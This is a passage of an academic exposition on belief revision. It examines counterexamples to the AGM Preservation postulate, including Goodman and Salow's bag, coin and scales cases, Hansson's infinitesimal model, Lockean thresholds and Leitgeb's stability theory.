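The case doesn't refute the postulate if she learned only that each witness said something, because those facts don't contradict one another. Lin worries that this reasoning has no clear stopping point. If "the coin landed tails" isn't news because she only learned that Dora said so, perhaps "Dora said so" isn't news either, because she only learned that Dora uttered certain words. Then one piece of news would almost never contradict another, and a theory of how to respond to such contradictions would rarely apply. Goodman and Salow accept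 a similar result. They hold that people can learn only truths, which never contradict each other, so they regard contradictory news as a pseudo-problem.

In *When is an example a counterexample?*, Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) argue that Stalnaker's case leaves out information needed to determine what the agent should believe. They build probability models that include the reports as well as the coins. If the witnesses' errors are independent, she should end up believing that the second coin landed tails. If Carla's and Dora's reports tend to be right or wrong together, Elmer's correction of Carla also discredits Dora, and she should believe that it landed heads. Both models fit the story as Stalnaker told it, and both can satisfy the AGM postulates. Pacuit and colleagues write that a good counterexample "is packaged for self-assembly", meaning that it comes with the details that matter.

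They also recognize the opposite danger, that a defender could dismiss every counterexample as a misapplication of the theory. To tell misapplications from genuine counterexamples, they compare a simple description of the case, which contains only the facts learned, with a richer one that includes how the person learned them. In the Monty Hall game, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. The two remaining doors seem equally likely to hide the prize if the contestant considers only that it isn't behind the opened door, but the door she didn't pick has a two-thirds chance once she also considers how the host chose which door to open. When the two descriptions lead to different answers, the fault may lie in how someone applied the theory. A case might be a genuine counterexample if no richer description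 allowed the person to reach the right beliefs by ruling out possibilities and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest.

The composers story has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify how Nora's three opinions are related. Suppose she took the two about Bizet and Satie from one list of French composers, which is either right about both or wrong about both. When she learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, she should suspect the list and immediately stop believing that Satie is French. Preservation permits this because the news contradicted her beliefs. If her opinions are instead independent and equally reliable, her confidence about Satie never changes, so she has no reason to give up the belief. The judgment that she should keep the belief after the first discovery and drop it after the second fits neither version.

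It does fit a third. Suppose her opinions are independent, and she has a 95% chance of being right about Verdi and a 90% chance of being right about each of the others. After the first discovery, the probability that Verdi and Bizet are both Italian is about 68%, so she may well suspend judgment. After the second, her confidence that Satie is French falls from 90% to 81%. If she needs 85% to believe it, she loses the belief on hearing compatible news, even though she can compare every pair of worlds.

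## Can evidence that is only just sufficient produce counterexamples?

In the last version of the composers story, Nora lost her belief about Satie because her confidence in it had been only slightly above the level needed for belief. Goodman and Salow base their main argument against Preservation on a simpler case of this kind. A bag of ten balls is either unbiased, with five red and five black, or red-biased, with six red and four black. Nora knows this and at first considers the two possibilities equally likely. She draws a ball at random, notes its color, puts it back and draws again. The bag is in fact red-biased.

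### The bag

The chance of drawing a red ball is .6 if the bag is red-biased and .5 if it isn't, so each red ball multiplies the odds that the bag is red-biased by 1.2. The chance of drawing a black ball is .4 if the bag is red-biased and .5 if it isn't, so each black ball multiplies those odds by .8. Suppose Nora believes the bag is red-biased whenever that has a probability of at least .95, and she draws seventeen red balls in a row.

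| Draws so far | Odds of red bias | Probability of red bias | Does Nora believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | .500 | no |
| 16 red | 18.5 to 1 | .949 | no |
| 17 red | 22.2 to 1 | .957 | yes |
| 17 red, then 1 black | 17.7 to 1 | .947 | no |

Before the eighteenth draw, the chance of a black ball is about .40. Nora can't rule out anything that likely, so a black ball is compatible with her beliefs. When she draws one, the probability of red bias falls below .95 and she gives up her belief in that bias, although Preservation requires her to keep it.

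A run of seventeen red balls is rare, and in practice it might make Nora doubt her beliefs about the bag's contents. But she can reach the same point through more ordinary draws. Once she has drawn 90 red balls and 60 black ones, in any order, the probability of red bias is about .953. If the last of these was red, the probability was about .945 before that draw, and drawing a black ball next would lower it to .943.

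### The argument without a threshold

The threshold of .95 only illustrates the case. Goodman and Salow's own argument doesn't mention a threshold, and someone can accept it without thinking that belief depends on one:

1. Unless Nora is very unlucky, there will be a first draw after which her evidence supports believing that the bag is red-biased. Call it draw n.
2. Draw n is red, because a black ball is evidence against red bias.
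3. Even if Nora were certain that the bag is red-biased, four balls in ten would be black, so she should have no opinion about the color of the next ball. A black ball on the next draw is therefore compatible with her beliefs.
4. One red ball and one black ball together can't favor a bag with more red balls over a bag with equal numbers. Since Nora's evidence didn't support the belief before draw n, it doesn't support it after a red ball on draw n and a black ball on the next.
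5. So if Nora always believes exactly what her evidence supports, she gives up a belief on learning something compatible with her beliefs.

Step 4 holds because the chance of drawing a red ball and then a black one is .6 × .4 = .24 if the bag is red-biased and .5 × .5 = .25 if it isn't. The pair is therefore very weak evidence *against* red bias.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a threshold of .999, Nora needs thirty-eight red balls in a row, and a black ball immediately afterward again takes her below the threshold. The case also avoids two difficulties with the composers example. Nora can easily compare the two hypotheses about the bag, and she sees each ball herself, so she doesn't have to rely on a witness who might be unreliable.

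Once her evidence is well above the standard, a single black ball makes no difference to what she believes. After thirty red balls and one black, for example, the probability of red bias is still about .995. But someone who believes as much as her evidence allows usually has some belief that is only just supported, so Preservation can fail outside the rare moments when a person has just formed a belief. Two other cases illustrate this.

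### The coin

Someone is going to flip a fair coin until it lands heads. Goodman and Salow work out what Nora should believe about the number of flips, using a probability threshold of .99 for belief. The coin has about a .984 chance of landing heads within six flips and about a .992 chance within seven. So Nora's strongest belief about the number of flips is that there will be at most seven.

The coin then lands tails on the first flip, which was compatible with what Nora believed and had a chance of one half. She is now in the same position as before the flip, so she believes that the coin will land heads within the *next* seven flips, making at most eight in all. She has given up her belief that there would be at most seven, which now has a probability of only .984. Each further tail has the same effect.

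Suppose she obeyed Preservation instead and kept her original belief. Each tail from the second to the sixth would also be compatible with her beliefs, so after six tails she would still believe that there will be at most seven flips. It would follow that the next flip lands heads. She would be committing the gambler's fallacy, because she would be sure that a fair coin will land heads on its next flip simply because it had landed tails so often.

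### The scales

Bjorn wants to know how much he weighs, and he finds two cheap digital scales on display in a shop. He has so little idea of his weight beforehand that his beliefs depend almost entirely on the readings. After he steps on one scale, he believes his weight is within some distance c of its reading. After he steps on the other as well, he believes his weight is within c/√2, or about .71c, of the average reading. The range is narrower because independent errors tend to cancel.

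Suppose that c is 2 pounds and the first scale reads 175. Bjorn believes that he weighs between 173 and 177 pounds. Since he might weigh 177, he should leave open that the other scale will read 177, and it does. The average is 176, so he now believes that he weighs between about 174.6 and 177.4 pounds. His beliefs have become more precise overall, but he has given up the belief that he weighs at most 177.

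In general, Bjorn's new range extends beyond his old one whenever the readings differ by more than about .59c. Before he steps on the second scale, he believes that the readings won't differ by more than about 1.41c. Preservation therefore fails for a belief about his weight whenever the difference is between these two values. Goodman and Salow calculate how often this happens, assuming that the two scales' errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, and that c is large enough to give Bjorn's beliefs a 95% chance of being true.

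| Difference between readings | Effect on Bjorn's beliefs about his weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| at most .59c | he keeps them all | about 58% |
| between .59c and 1.41c | he loses one after compatible news | about 37% |
| more than 1.41c | Preservation doesn't apply, because he expected a smaller difference | about 5% |

So under these assumptions, a careful person who weighs himself twice will violate Preservation more than a third of the time.

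The scales also show why adding beliefs together is a poor way to combine measurements. If Bjorn had used only the second scale, he would have believed he weighed between 175 and 179 pounds. Adding that to the belief from the first scale gives a range of 175 to 177, which is more precise than the two readings justify. But if both scales had read 175, adding the beliefs would have left the range at 173 to 177, even though the two readings together justify a narrower one, from about 173.6 to 176.4. Goodman and Salow (2022) make the same point about knowledge in *Epistemology Normalized*: what Bjorn knows after two measurements isn't simply the conjunction of what he would have known from each alone.

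### How a sufficient gap closes

In AGM's models, a person rules out a world if a more plausible one fits her evidence, however small the difference. Goodman and Salow require a sufficient gap, a difference in plausibility large enough to entitle her to rule out the less plausible world. She therefore leaves open every world that fits her evidence unless another that fits it is sufficiently more plausible. (Goodman and Salow call worlds more or less "normal", but say that "plausible" would do as well.)

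Many small differences in plausibility can add up to a sufficient one. In the coin case, we can number the worlds by the flip on which the coin first lands heads, so that worlds with lower numbers are more plausible. At a threshold of .99, the gap between two worlds is sufficient if their numbers differ by at least seven.

1. At the start, world 1 is the most plausible. World 8 is seven places below it, so Nora rules out world 8. World 7 is only six places below, so she leaves it open.
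2. The coin lands tails, which eliminates world 1.
3. World 2 is now the most plausible. World 8 is only six places below it, so Nora has to leave world 8 open again.

Worlds 2 to 7, which she had left open all along, were each more plausible than world 8. In an AGM model, that would be enough to keep world 8 ruled out. Here, none of them was more plausible by a large enough margin, so world 8 stayed ruled out only as long as world 1 was available. Booth and Varzinczak's overlapping intervals lead to the same kind of loss of belief.

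Bjorn's weight works in the same way if we measure how implausible a world is by adding the squares of the two scales' errors. With c at 2 pounds, a gap is sufficient if it exceeds 4. Suppose he weighs 177.3 pounds and the scales read 175 and 177. The errors are 2.3 and .3, and their squares add up to about 5.4. Before the second reading, the most plausible world has no errors, so the gap is about 5.4, which is sufficient. After the second reading, the scales can't both be exactly right. In the most plausible remaining world, he weighs 176 and each scale is off by one pound, which gives a sum of 2. The gap has shrunk to about 3.4, so he can no longer rule out that he weighs 177.3.

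The bag example works slightly differently if Nora considers only whether the bag is biased. Drawing a black ball then directly reduces the lead that "red-biased" has over "unbiased" until the lead is no longer sufficient, but it eliminates neither hypothesis.

Goodman and Salow prove that Preservation holds if all the worlds that fit a person's evidence are comparable, new evidence doesn't change how they compare, and every difference in plausibility is sufficient. In the composers case, the critic gives up comparability. In the coin and scales cases, the first two conditions hold, but some differences in plausibility aren't sufficient.

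This also protects the cases from Schultheis's objection to the composers, that Nora would lose her belief about Satie whichever answer she got. If the coin lands heads on the first flip, Nora keeps her belief that there will be at most seven flips. If the next ball is red, she keeps her belief that the bag is biased. (Pearson (2025), in *Belief revision revised*, argues that a person can sometimes be justified in believing something even though either answer to a question would undermine it.)

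### Evidence and inductive belief

All three cases depend on a distinction between evidence and inductive beliefs, which AGM doesn't make. Nora's *evidence* consists of the colors of the balls she has drawn and what she knows about how the bag was filled. Her belief that the bag is red-biased is an *inductive belief*, because her evidence doesn't logically entail it. As she draws more balls, her evidence only grows, but she may gain or lose inductive beliefs because they depend on everything she has observed so far.

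An AGM belief set K contains both observations, such as "the third ball was red", and conclusions drawn from them, such as "the bag is red-biased". When new information contradicts K, AGM can give observations priority by ranking worlds in which Nora misremembers a ball as less plausible than worlds in which she is wrong about the bag. But the ranking plays no part when the new information is compatible with K. Preservation then requires Nora to keep everything in K, whether it is the color of a ball she saw or a conclusion she can only just support.

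The line between evidence and inference is partly a matter of convenience. Goodman and Salow treat the scales' readings as evidence because Bjorn's question is how much he weighs, not whether he has misread the display, though they would be happy to call evidence "starting points" instead. Someone who thinks that even the reading is inferred from visual experience can draw the line earlier, and Bjorn's belief about his weight will still be inductive. The assumption that Nora never misperceives or forgets a color is also an idealization. But allowing for such errors wouldn't help defend Preservation, since she gives up the belief for an unrelated reason.

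Goodman and Salow use "belief" for a state that aims at knowledge, so a person shouldn't disregard a possibility if, given her evidence, she has no hope of knowing that it is false. Belief in this sense is close to being sure. It is stronger than thinking that a particular horse will win a race, and weaker than the absolute certainty Descartes was looking for.

### Can a defender reject the inductive beliefs?

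A defender of Preservation can deny that Nora should ever have believed that the bag was red-biased, or that there would be at most seven flips. Martin Smith takes this approach to the coin. On his account, a person may rule out a possibility only if it would need more explanation than some alternative that fits her evidence. Ten tails in a row from a fair coin need no special explanation, because they are as much a matter of chance as any other sequence. So Nora shouldn't believe anything about the number of flips that her evidence doesn't entail, and if she doesn't, she would have no such belief to lose.

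In reply, Goodman and Salow describe a bag containing two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Nora picks one without looking and flips it a hundred times, and it lands heads every time. Surely she can now believe that it is the double-headed coin. But suppose, as Smith holds, that all sequences from a fair coin are equally plausible, and that evidence eliminates possibilities without changing how plausible the remaining ones are relative to each other.

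1. After a hundred heads, two possibilities are left: the coin is double-headed, or it is fair and happened to land heads every time.
2. To believe that it is double-headed, Nora has to consider that possibility sufficiently more plausible than a fair coin that lands heads a hundred times.
3. Since all sequences from a fair coin are equally plausible, "double-headed" must then be sufficiently more plausible than every one of them.
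4. But in that case she should have believed that the coin was double-headed before she flipped it.

That last result is absurd, so on these assumptions Nora can never learn from the flips that the coin is double-headed. Smith similarly accepts that even if we discovered that the same person had won a lottery fifty years in a row, we wouldn't be justified in believing that someone had rigged it.

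This position is consistent, but it is hard to limit to coins and lotteries. The philosopher Andrew Bacon has pointed out that the two-coin case is a simple model of how scientists discover laws of nature, by seeing the same result repeatedly and concluding that it isn't a coincidence. The problem also extends to measurement, because the error in a scale's reading is partly the sum of many small chance effects, much like the excess of heads over tails in a long series of flips. If differences in chance outcomes can never make one possibility less plausible than another, Bjorn can't rule out a huge error, so he learns almost nothing about his weight.

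The bag example shows especially clearly why rejecting the inductive belief is hard to defend. Suppose Nora draws ten thousand balls, and six thousand are red. The odds in favor of red bias are now greater than 10⁸⁷ to one. If she may now believe that the bag is biased toward red, there was some earlier draw at which she first became entitled to believe it, and Goodman and Salow's argument applies to that draw. A defender of Preservation who rejects the inductive belief therefore has to say that she should still suspend judgment.

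A related reply is that only certainties count as beliefs. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, notes that Preservation follows if we identify belief with a probability of 1 and people update by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for responding to evidence. Under this rule, a proposition with probability 1 keeps that probability when the person learns anything to which she had given a probability above 0.

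In the bag case, however, Nora never becomes certain. Each ball multiplies the odds by 1.2 or .8, and no finite number of such steps brings the probability to 1. If belief requires certainty, then, she again can't come to believe that the bag is red-biased by drawing from it. She could round the probability up to 1 after seventeen red balls, but that isn't conditionalization, and it would leave her certain of red bias however many black balls she drew afterward. (Theories that connect belief with high probability in other ways have more room to maneuver.)

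Preservation is a plausible rule for evidence if it is restricted to certainties. For example, Nora shouldn't stop believing that the third ball was red just because the eighteenth is black. But AGM's supporters offer Preservation as a rule for all beliefs, and most of what people believe about the world goes beyond their evidence.

### Can a belief earn the right to stay?

Goodman and Salow assume that Nora believes exactly what her evidence supports at each point. A defender who values keeping beliefs might reject this assumption, because it may take more evidence to form a belief than to keep one. Eighteen draws might then be too few for a newcomer to believe that the bag is red-biased, but enough for Nora to keep believing it.

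One problem is that her beliefs would depend on the order of the draws. If the single black ball had come first, the probability of red bias would never have reached .95, and she wouldn't have formed the belief. Because it comes last, she keeps the belief. Yet she draws the same eighteen balls either way, and since she puts each one back, their order is irrelevant to what the bag contains.

Even if someone accepts this to avoid changing their mind too often, a limited preference for existing beliefs doesn't save Preservation. Suppose Nora forms the belief at .95 and keeps it until the probability falls below .90. After seventeen red balls and four black ones, the probability is still about .901. A fifth black ball takes it to about .88, and she gives up the belief. She had no more reason to rule out that ball than any of the earlier ones, so she still violates Preservation, only four draws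 later than she would have without the preference.

To satisfy Preservation, she would have to keep believing that the bag is red-biased as long as each new ball is compatible with her beliefs. After seventeen red balls and seventeen black ones, the bag is twice as likely to be unbiased as red-biased. If she never had a view about the color of the next ball, she would still have to keep this belief to satisfy Preservation.

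### Did Nora already expect no black ball?

The remaining reply is to accept Nora's inductive belief but deny that the news was compatible with her other beliefs. This is a good answer to many everyday examples. Salow discusses someone who reads in the *Times* that Arsenal won last night's match, and who would stop believing it if the *Guardian* reported a different result. If she trusts the *Times* report, she also expects the *Guardian*, a decent newspaper, to report a win. A different report would contradict that expectation, so Preservation wouldn't apply. She may think some less reliable newspapers could well have got the result wrong, but she wouldn't change her mind because of them.

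The philosopher Roy Sorensen's example of a parked car is similar. Sorensen believes that his car is where he left it, and would give up the belief if his friend Doug told him otherwise. But this conflicts with Preservation only if he also thinks that Doug might say so. In ordinary cases, people don't expect to get evidence strong enough to overturn their beliefs.

The bag case differs from the *Guardian* case because Nora's support is only just sufficient, so even weak evidence can overturn her belief, and weak evidence of this kind is common. False reports in the *Guardian* are rare, but four draws in ten will produce a black ball even if her belief is true. To rule out a black ball, she would have to be sure of something with a probability of about .60.

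A defender might say that Nora does believe that the next ball will be red, in the sense that this is her best guess. But in that sense, she should also believe that the bag is red-biased after a single red ball, when the probability is about .55. Goodman and Salow's argument is about a stronger attitude, and switching to best guesses doesn't explain what Nora should be *sure* of after a black ball.

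Another version of the reply describes Nora's question in more detail. Goodman and Salow use a different example to show how this can help. Nora draws an ace of spades from a deck that is either fair or consists of 52 aces of spades, and the chance that it is fair is 90%. With a threshold of .85, she should at first believe that the deck is fair, and after seeing the card she should believe that it is a trick deck. If her question was only whether the deck is fair, the ace was compatible with her beliefs. But if her question was also whether she would draw the ace of spades, she initially believed both that the deck was fair and that she wouldn't draw it. The ace contradicts this, so Preservation no longer applies.

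The same move does not work in the bag example. Suppose that after seventeen red balls, Nora asks both whether the bag is biased and what color the next ball will be.

| Possibility | Probability before the draw | Probability after a black ball |
|---|---|---|
| red-biased, next ball red | .574 | 0 |
| red-biased, next ball black | .383 | .947 |
| unbiased, next ball red | .022 | 0 |
| unbiased, next ball black | .022 | .053 |

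The two possibilities in which the bag is red-biased have a total probability of .957, which meets the threshold of .95, but neither meets it alone. Nora therefore rules out that the bag is unbiased and leaves open both colors for the next ball. After a black ball, the probability of the only remaining possibility with a red-biased bag falls just short of .95, so she has to suspend judgment, as she did with the less detailed question.

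Finally, a defender could grant that Nora doesn't rule out a black ball on the next draw, but say that she does rule out a long run of them. Enough black balls in a row would then contradict her beliefs, and Preservation would allow her to stop believing that the bag is red-biased. This doesn't explain why she should keep the belief after one black ball, and it leads back to the gambler's fallacy. Suppose she believes that the next four balls won't all be black, but leaves open that the next three will be. If she then draws three black balls, Preservation requires her to keep believing that all four won't be black. She must therefore conclude that the next ball will be red, although the chance of that is only about .59.

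## Can Preservation hold if belief depends on probability?

Preservation fails in the bag case if Nora believes whatever has a probability of at least .95. Some other ways of connecting belief with probability guarantee Preservation, but they also limit what she can come to believe.

### Belief as certainty

Suppose Nora believes exactly the sentences to which she gives probability 1, and responds to news by conditionalization. When she learns p, her new probability for any sentence q is her old probability for q given p:

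P(q | p) = P(p ∧ q) / P(p)

Bayesian updating and AGM then agree completely about compatible news. If p is compatible with K, then ¬p has a probability below 1, so P(p) is above 0 and the formula applies. The rest of the proof is a chain of equivalences:

1. After the update, Nora believes q exactly when P(q | p) = 1.
2. That happens exactly when P(p ∧ ¬q) = 0, because otherwise p ∧ ¬q would take up a share of p's probability.
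3. "If p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So P(p ∧ ¬q) = 0 exactly when "if p then q" has probability 1, which means that K contains it.
4. K contains "if p then q" exactly when q follows from K together with p, that is, when q is in K+p.

So K\*p = K+p, which is Vacuity. If there are finitely many worlds, Nora leaves open the ones with positive probability. Conditionalization eliminates those where p is false and multiplies the probabilities of the others by the same number. A world with probability 0 stays at 0, so she never reopens a world she has ruled out.

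For the same reason, she can never give up a certainty. Suppose she is certain that at least one of Greta and Hugo is in, and then learns that Greta is out. She is now certain that Hugo is in, so "Hugo is out" has probability 0. If Hugo then phones from home, she can't conditionalize on his being out, because that would require dividing by zero. She could have avoided this by being slightly less sure about the light, but conditionalization also makes her certain of whatever she learns. Even if the colleague later admits to having confused Greta with someone else, she will remain certain that Greta is out. Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, calls this the accumulation problem, in which a person keeps gaining certainties and can't lose any.

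Nora could reserve probability 1 for logical truths. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey recommended, for other reasons, that scientists report only the probabilities of hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them. But if Nora believes only what she is certain of, she would then have no beliefs about the office. Hansson objects that people take many claims for granted because the claims are certain enough, and that reasoning from them takes much less work than calculating with probabilities.

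### Infinitesimal doubts

Hansson's own solution uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals as well as the real numbers. A positive infinitesimal is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. In Hansson's model, Nora believes a sentence if its probability is 1 or infinitesimally less than 1. Her beliefs are closed under conjunction, because the probability that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false, and the sum of two infinitesimals is also infinitesimal.

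Let ε be a positive infinitesimal. Its square, ε², is infinitely smaller still. Just before Hugo phones, Nora's probabilities might be these:

| World | Who is in? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| w3 | only Hugo | 1 − ε − 2ε² |
| w4 | nobody | ε |
| w1 | both | ε² |
| w2 | only Greta | ε² |

She believes that only Hugo is in. His call eliminates w1 and w3, and the probability of w4 becomes ε/(ε + ε²), or 1/(1 + ε), which is infinitesimally short of 1. So she now believes that nobody is in. The sizes of the infinitesimals rank the worlds by plausibility, with w3 in the innermost sphere, w4 in the next, and w1 and w2 outside.

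If she simply conditionalized, the worlds where Hugo is in would drop to 0 and she could never return to them. Hansson therefore adapts a rule of Jeffrey's, under which she leaves the negation of the news an infinitesimal probability, δ:

new P(q) = (1 − δ) × P(q | p) + δ × P(q | ¬p)

For a single revision, this makes no difference to what she believes, but it records what she would think if the news turned out to be false. Two older proposals also handle news with probability 0. One takes conditional probabilities as basic, and the other uses a ranked sequence of probability functions. Hansson objects that neither handles repeated change well. The first gives her new probabilities but no new conditional probabilities to use next time, and the second erases what she would need if she later learned ¬p. With infinitesimals she can go on revising, and Hansson shows in *Iterated AGM Revision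 Based on Probability Revision* (2023) that the results fit the standard axioms for repeated revision.

Hansson proves that for a language with finitely many atomic sentences, this model matches AGM almost exactly. If Nora gives every consistent sentence a probability above 0, her revisions satisfy all eight postulates whenever the news is consistent. Conversely, every AGM revision by consistent news comes from some hyperreal probability function. The two models differ only when someone tells her a contradiction. AGM would have her believe every sentence, while in Hansson's model she ignores the contradiction.

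Preservation holds here. If p is compatible with her beliefs, its probability isn't infinitesimal. If she believes q, her doubt about q is at most infinitesimal. Learning p can at most divide that doubt by p's probability, and an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is still infinitesimal.

Hansson suggests only that the model behaves as people's beliefs do, not that people really assign infinitesimal probabilities. The model also fits a finding, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as well supported, that people don't fully believe something while assigning it a degree of uncertainty. In the model, Nora either fully believes a sentence or has an ordinary amount of doubt about it.

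She can now give up full beliefs, but drawing from the bag still can't lead her to believe that it is red-biased, because no finite number of draws makes an ordinary doubt infinitesimal.

### Belief above a threshold

The obvious alternative is that Nora should believe q exactly when P(q) ≥ t, for some threshold t below 1. Henry Kyburg proposed such a criterion in 1961, and Richard Foley later named it the Lockean thesis after John Locke, although Locke never stated such a threshold. After learning p, Nora should then believe exactly the sentences whose probability given p is at least t.

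*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* identifies two serious drawbacks of the thesis, both unrelated to Preservation. First, beliefs aren't closed under conjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with a threshold of .95. Suppose two sentences are both true with probability .94, and each is true without the other with probability .02. Nora believes each sentence, since its probability is .96, but she doesn't believe their conjunction. Second, her beliefs can be inconsistent. If a lottery has a hundred tickets and exactly one winner, she believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win.

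A defender of AGM might therefore blame any Lockean counterexample to Preservation on the same problem. Shear and Fitelson answer with a case where the person's beliefs are closed and consistent both before and after the news. Nora will draw one object at random from an urn that contains four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. Her threshold for belief is .85. "It isn't the red square" has a probability of .9, and the only other claims about the object that reach .85 are those that follow from it. So she believes that the object isn't the red square, along with whatever follows from that.

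Then she learns that the object is red. That had a probability of .3, so it was compatible with her beliefs. Only three objects are left, and the probability that hers isn't the red square drops to 2/3, so she gives up that belief. If she followed Preservation, she would keep it and conclude that she is holding a circle.

Lockean revision always satisfies Inclusion, even though it can violate Preservation. The probability of "if p then q" is at least as high as the probability of q given p. So if Nora believes q after learning p, she already believed "if p then q", and q follows from that belief and p. According to Shear and Fitelson, Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly take this to suggest that a Lockean never really learns by induction, since she could have deduced each new belief from her old beliefs and what she learned. Shear and Fitelson think this conclusion is hasty, because what she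 learns can also undermine the old belief that the deduction needs. In the urn example, Nora could have deduced "it's a circle" from "it isn't the red square" and "it's red", but learning that the object is red is evidence that it is the red square.

### Why .62?

A Lockean can also lose beliefs when she learns something she already believes, but only if her beliefs aren't closed under conjunction. Suppose they are closed, and she believes both p and q. Then she believes p ∧ q, so P(p ∧ q) ≥ t. Since P(q | p) = P(p ∧ q)/P(p) and P(p) is at most 1, P(q | p) is also at least t, and she still believes q after learning p.

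Without closure, she may even go from believing q to believing ¬q. Suppose an object is drawn from an urn containing two red circles, four red squares and four black circles, and the threshold for belief is .6. "It's red" and "it's a circle" each have a probability of .6, so Nora believes both. She then learns that the object is red. Four of the six red objects are squares, so "it isn't a circle" now has a probability of about .67, and she believes that instead.

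This can't happen if the threshold is high enough. Suppose she believes p and q, learns p, and then believes ¬q.

1. Since she believed q, P(¬q) ≤ 1 − t. So P(p ∧ ¬q) ≤ 1 − t as well.
2. Since she believed p, P(p) ≥ t. Dividing, P(¬q | p) ≤ (1 − t)/t.
3. To believe ¬q after the news, she needs P(¬q | p) ≥ t. So (1 − t)/t ≥ t, which means that t² + t ≤ 1.
4. That holds only if t is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about .618.

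If t exceeds the inverse of the golden ratio, learning something she already believed can never reverse another of her beliefs. Shear and Fitelson call this number the golden threshold.

It appears again when they ask how low a threshold must be to guarantee Preservation. Suppose Nora's beliefs are closed and consistent, and she believes q but drops it on learning p, which is compatible with her beliefs.

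1. She didn't already believe p, because expected news costs her nothing when her beliefs are closed. So P(p) < t.
2. She drops q, so P(q | p) < t. Multiplying the two, P(p ∧ q) < t².
3. She didn't believe ¬(p ∧ q). If she had, then since she believed q, she would also have believed ¬p, and p wouldn't have been compatible. So P(p ∧ q) > 1 − t.
4. Therefore t² > 1 − t, which requires t to be greater than about .618.

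So Preservation never fails for closed and consistent Lockean beliefs if the threshold is .618 or lower. Shear and Fitelson, who credit the theorem to Jonathan Weisberg, conclude that AGM's supporters needn't restrict their theory to certainties and can also accept the Lockean thesis if they set the threshold in this range.

That holds for news compatible with a person's beliefs, but not for news that contradicts them. Suppose four possibilities have probabilities of .7, .1, .1 and .1, and the threshold for belief is .6. Nora believes the first, and her beliefs are closed and consistent. If she learns that it is false, the other three each have a probability of one third. Any two of them together have a probability of about .67, so she now believes of each pair that it contains the truth. But no possibility belongs to all three pairs, so her beliefs are inconsistent, which AGM forbids.

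A low threshold also makes it harder to meet the condition that her beliefs start out closed. At .618, a three-ticket lottery is enough to make them inconsistent. Most people would also need far more confidence than .618 to say they were sure of something.

### Paying for errors

Shear and Fitelson use the urn example to argue that AGM encourages people to risk believing falsehoods. Whenever a Lockean's beliefs are closed and consistent but violate Preservation, a person following AGM would believe everything the Lockean does and more. In the urn example, the additional beliefs include "it's a circle", which has a one-in-three chance of being false.

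Their argument assigns a value to being right or wrong. Suppose Nora scores r points for each true belief, loses w points for each false one, and scores nothing when she suspends judgment. Assume that w is greater than r. If the two were equal, believing that a fair coin will land heads and also believing that it will land tails would be no worse than having no opinion. The expected score from believing q is

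r × P(q) − w × (1 − P(q))

which is positive exactly when P(q) is greater than w/(r + w). So to maximize her expected score, she should follow the Lockean thesis with that fraction as her threshold. Shear and Fitelson take this result from Kevin Dorst.

A threshold of .85 corresponds to r = 3 and w = 17. Before Nora learns the object's color, believing that it isn't the red square has an expected score of 2.7 − 1.7, or 1 point. Afterward, the expected score is 2 − 5.7, or about −3.7 points, yet Preservation requires her to keep the belief. AGM and the Lockean thesis are only sure to agree when the threshold is no higher than .618, which means that w is at most about 1.62 times r and the person considers a false belief not much worse than a true one is good.

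The argument is most open to challenge over its scoring rule, which scores each belief separately and adds nothing for consistency. Someone who insists on closed and consistent beliefs can reject the rule in the lottery, where maximizing the score leads to a contradiction. That objection doesn't save Preservation in the urn case, because the beliefs with the best expected score there are already closed and consistent, so they also score best among the belief sets AGM allows. A defender of Preservation would have to say that keeping a belief has enough value in itself to outweigh the expected loss.

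Shear and Fitelson don't think rational beliefs must always be consistent. They side with Foley, who argued that requiring consistency would push people to believe only what is close to certain. Goodman and Salow disagree and reject the Lockean thesis for that reason, although they accept its implication that Preservation can fail.

### Beliefs that stay probable

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb wants to keep both consistency and a version of the threshold. As Julia Staffel, a critic of the theory, describes it, Leitgeb set out to reconcile three assumptions: rational beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction, rational degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, and the Lockean thesis is true. The proposal is that a belief has to be stable. Nora should believe q only if q would remain more probable than not whatever she learned, provided the news was compatible with her beliefs.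 (The theory also allows levels higher than one half.)

For finitely many worlds, this condition holds exactly when each world she leaves open is more probable than all the worlds she has ruled out put together. The most damaging news compatible with her beliefs eliminates every open world except the least probable one, and none of the worlds she has ruled out. Her beliefs then stay more probable than not only if the remaining open world is more probable than all the ruled-out worlds combined.

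The urn case passes the test if Nora treats each kind of object as one possibility. The three kinds she leaves open have probabilities of .4, .3 and .2, while the red square, which she rules out, has .1. Ruling out even one lottery ticket would fail the test, because each ticket still open would be exactly as likely to win as the one she ruled out. So she doesn't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose, and no contradiction arises.

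Leitgeb proved that the three assumptions hold together for *some* threshold exactly when a person's beliefs are stable at some level. Which thresholds work depends on the person's probabilities, so Nora can't choose a threshold first and then use it to determine what to believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates how low the probability of a belief can be. One world has a probability of .51, and forty-nine others have .01 each. Nora may believe that the first world is the actual one, since .51 is greater than .49. She can't rule out only some of the other worlds, because any she left open would have a probability of .01, which isn't greater than the total probability of those she had ruled out. So she can't believe that a particular one of these worlds isn't actual, which has a probability of .99, unless she also believes that the first world is actual, which has a probability of .51.

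### How much of AGM does stability deliver?

If Nora's beliefs are stable, she can always keep them when she learns a proposition p that is compatible with them. Each open world where p is true was more probable than all the ruled-out worlds together, so it is still more probable than the ruled-out worlds that remain after she learns p. Expanding her beliefs by p therefore gives her another stable set. For example, when she learns that the object from the urn is red, she can keep her belief and conclude that the object is a circle, because 2/3 is greater than 1/3.

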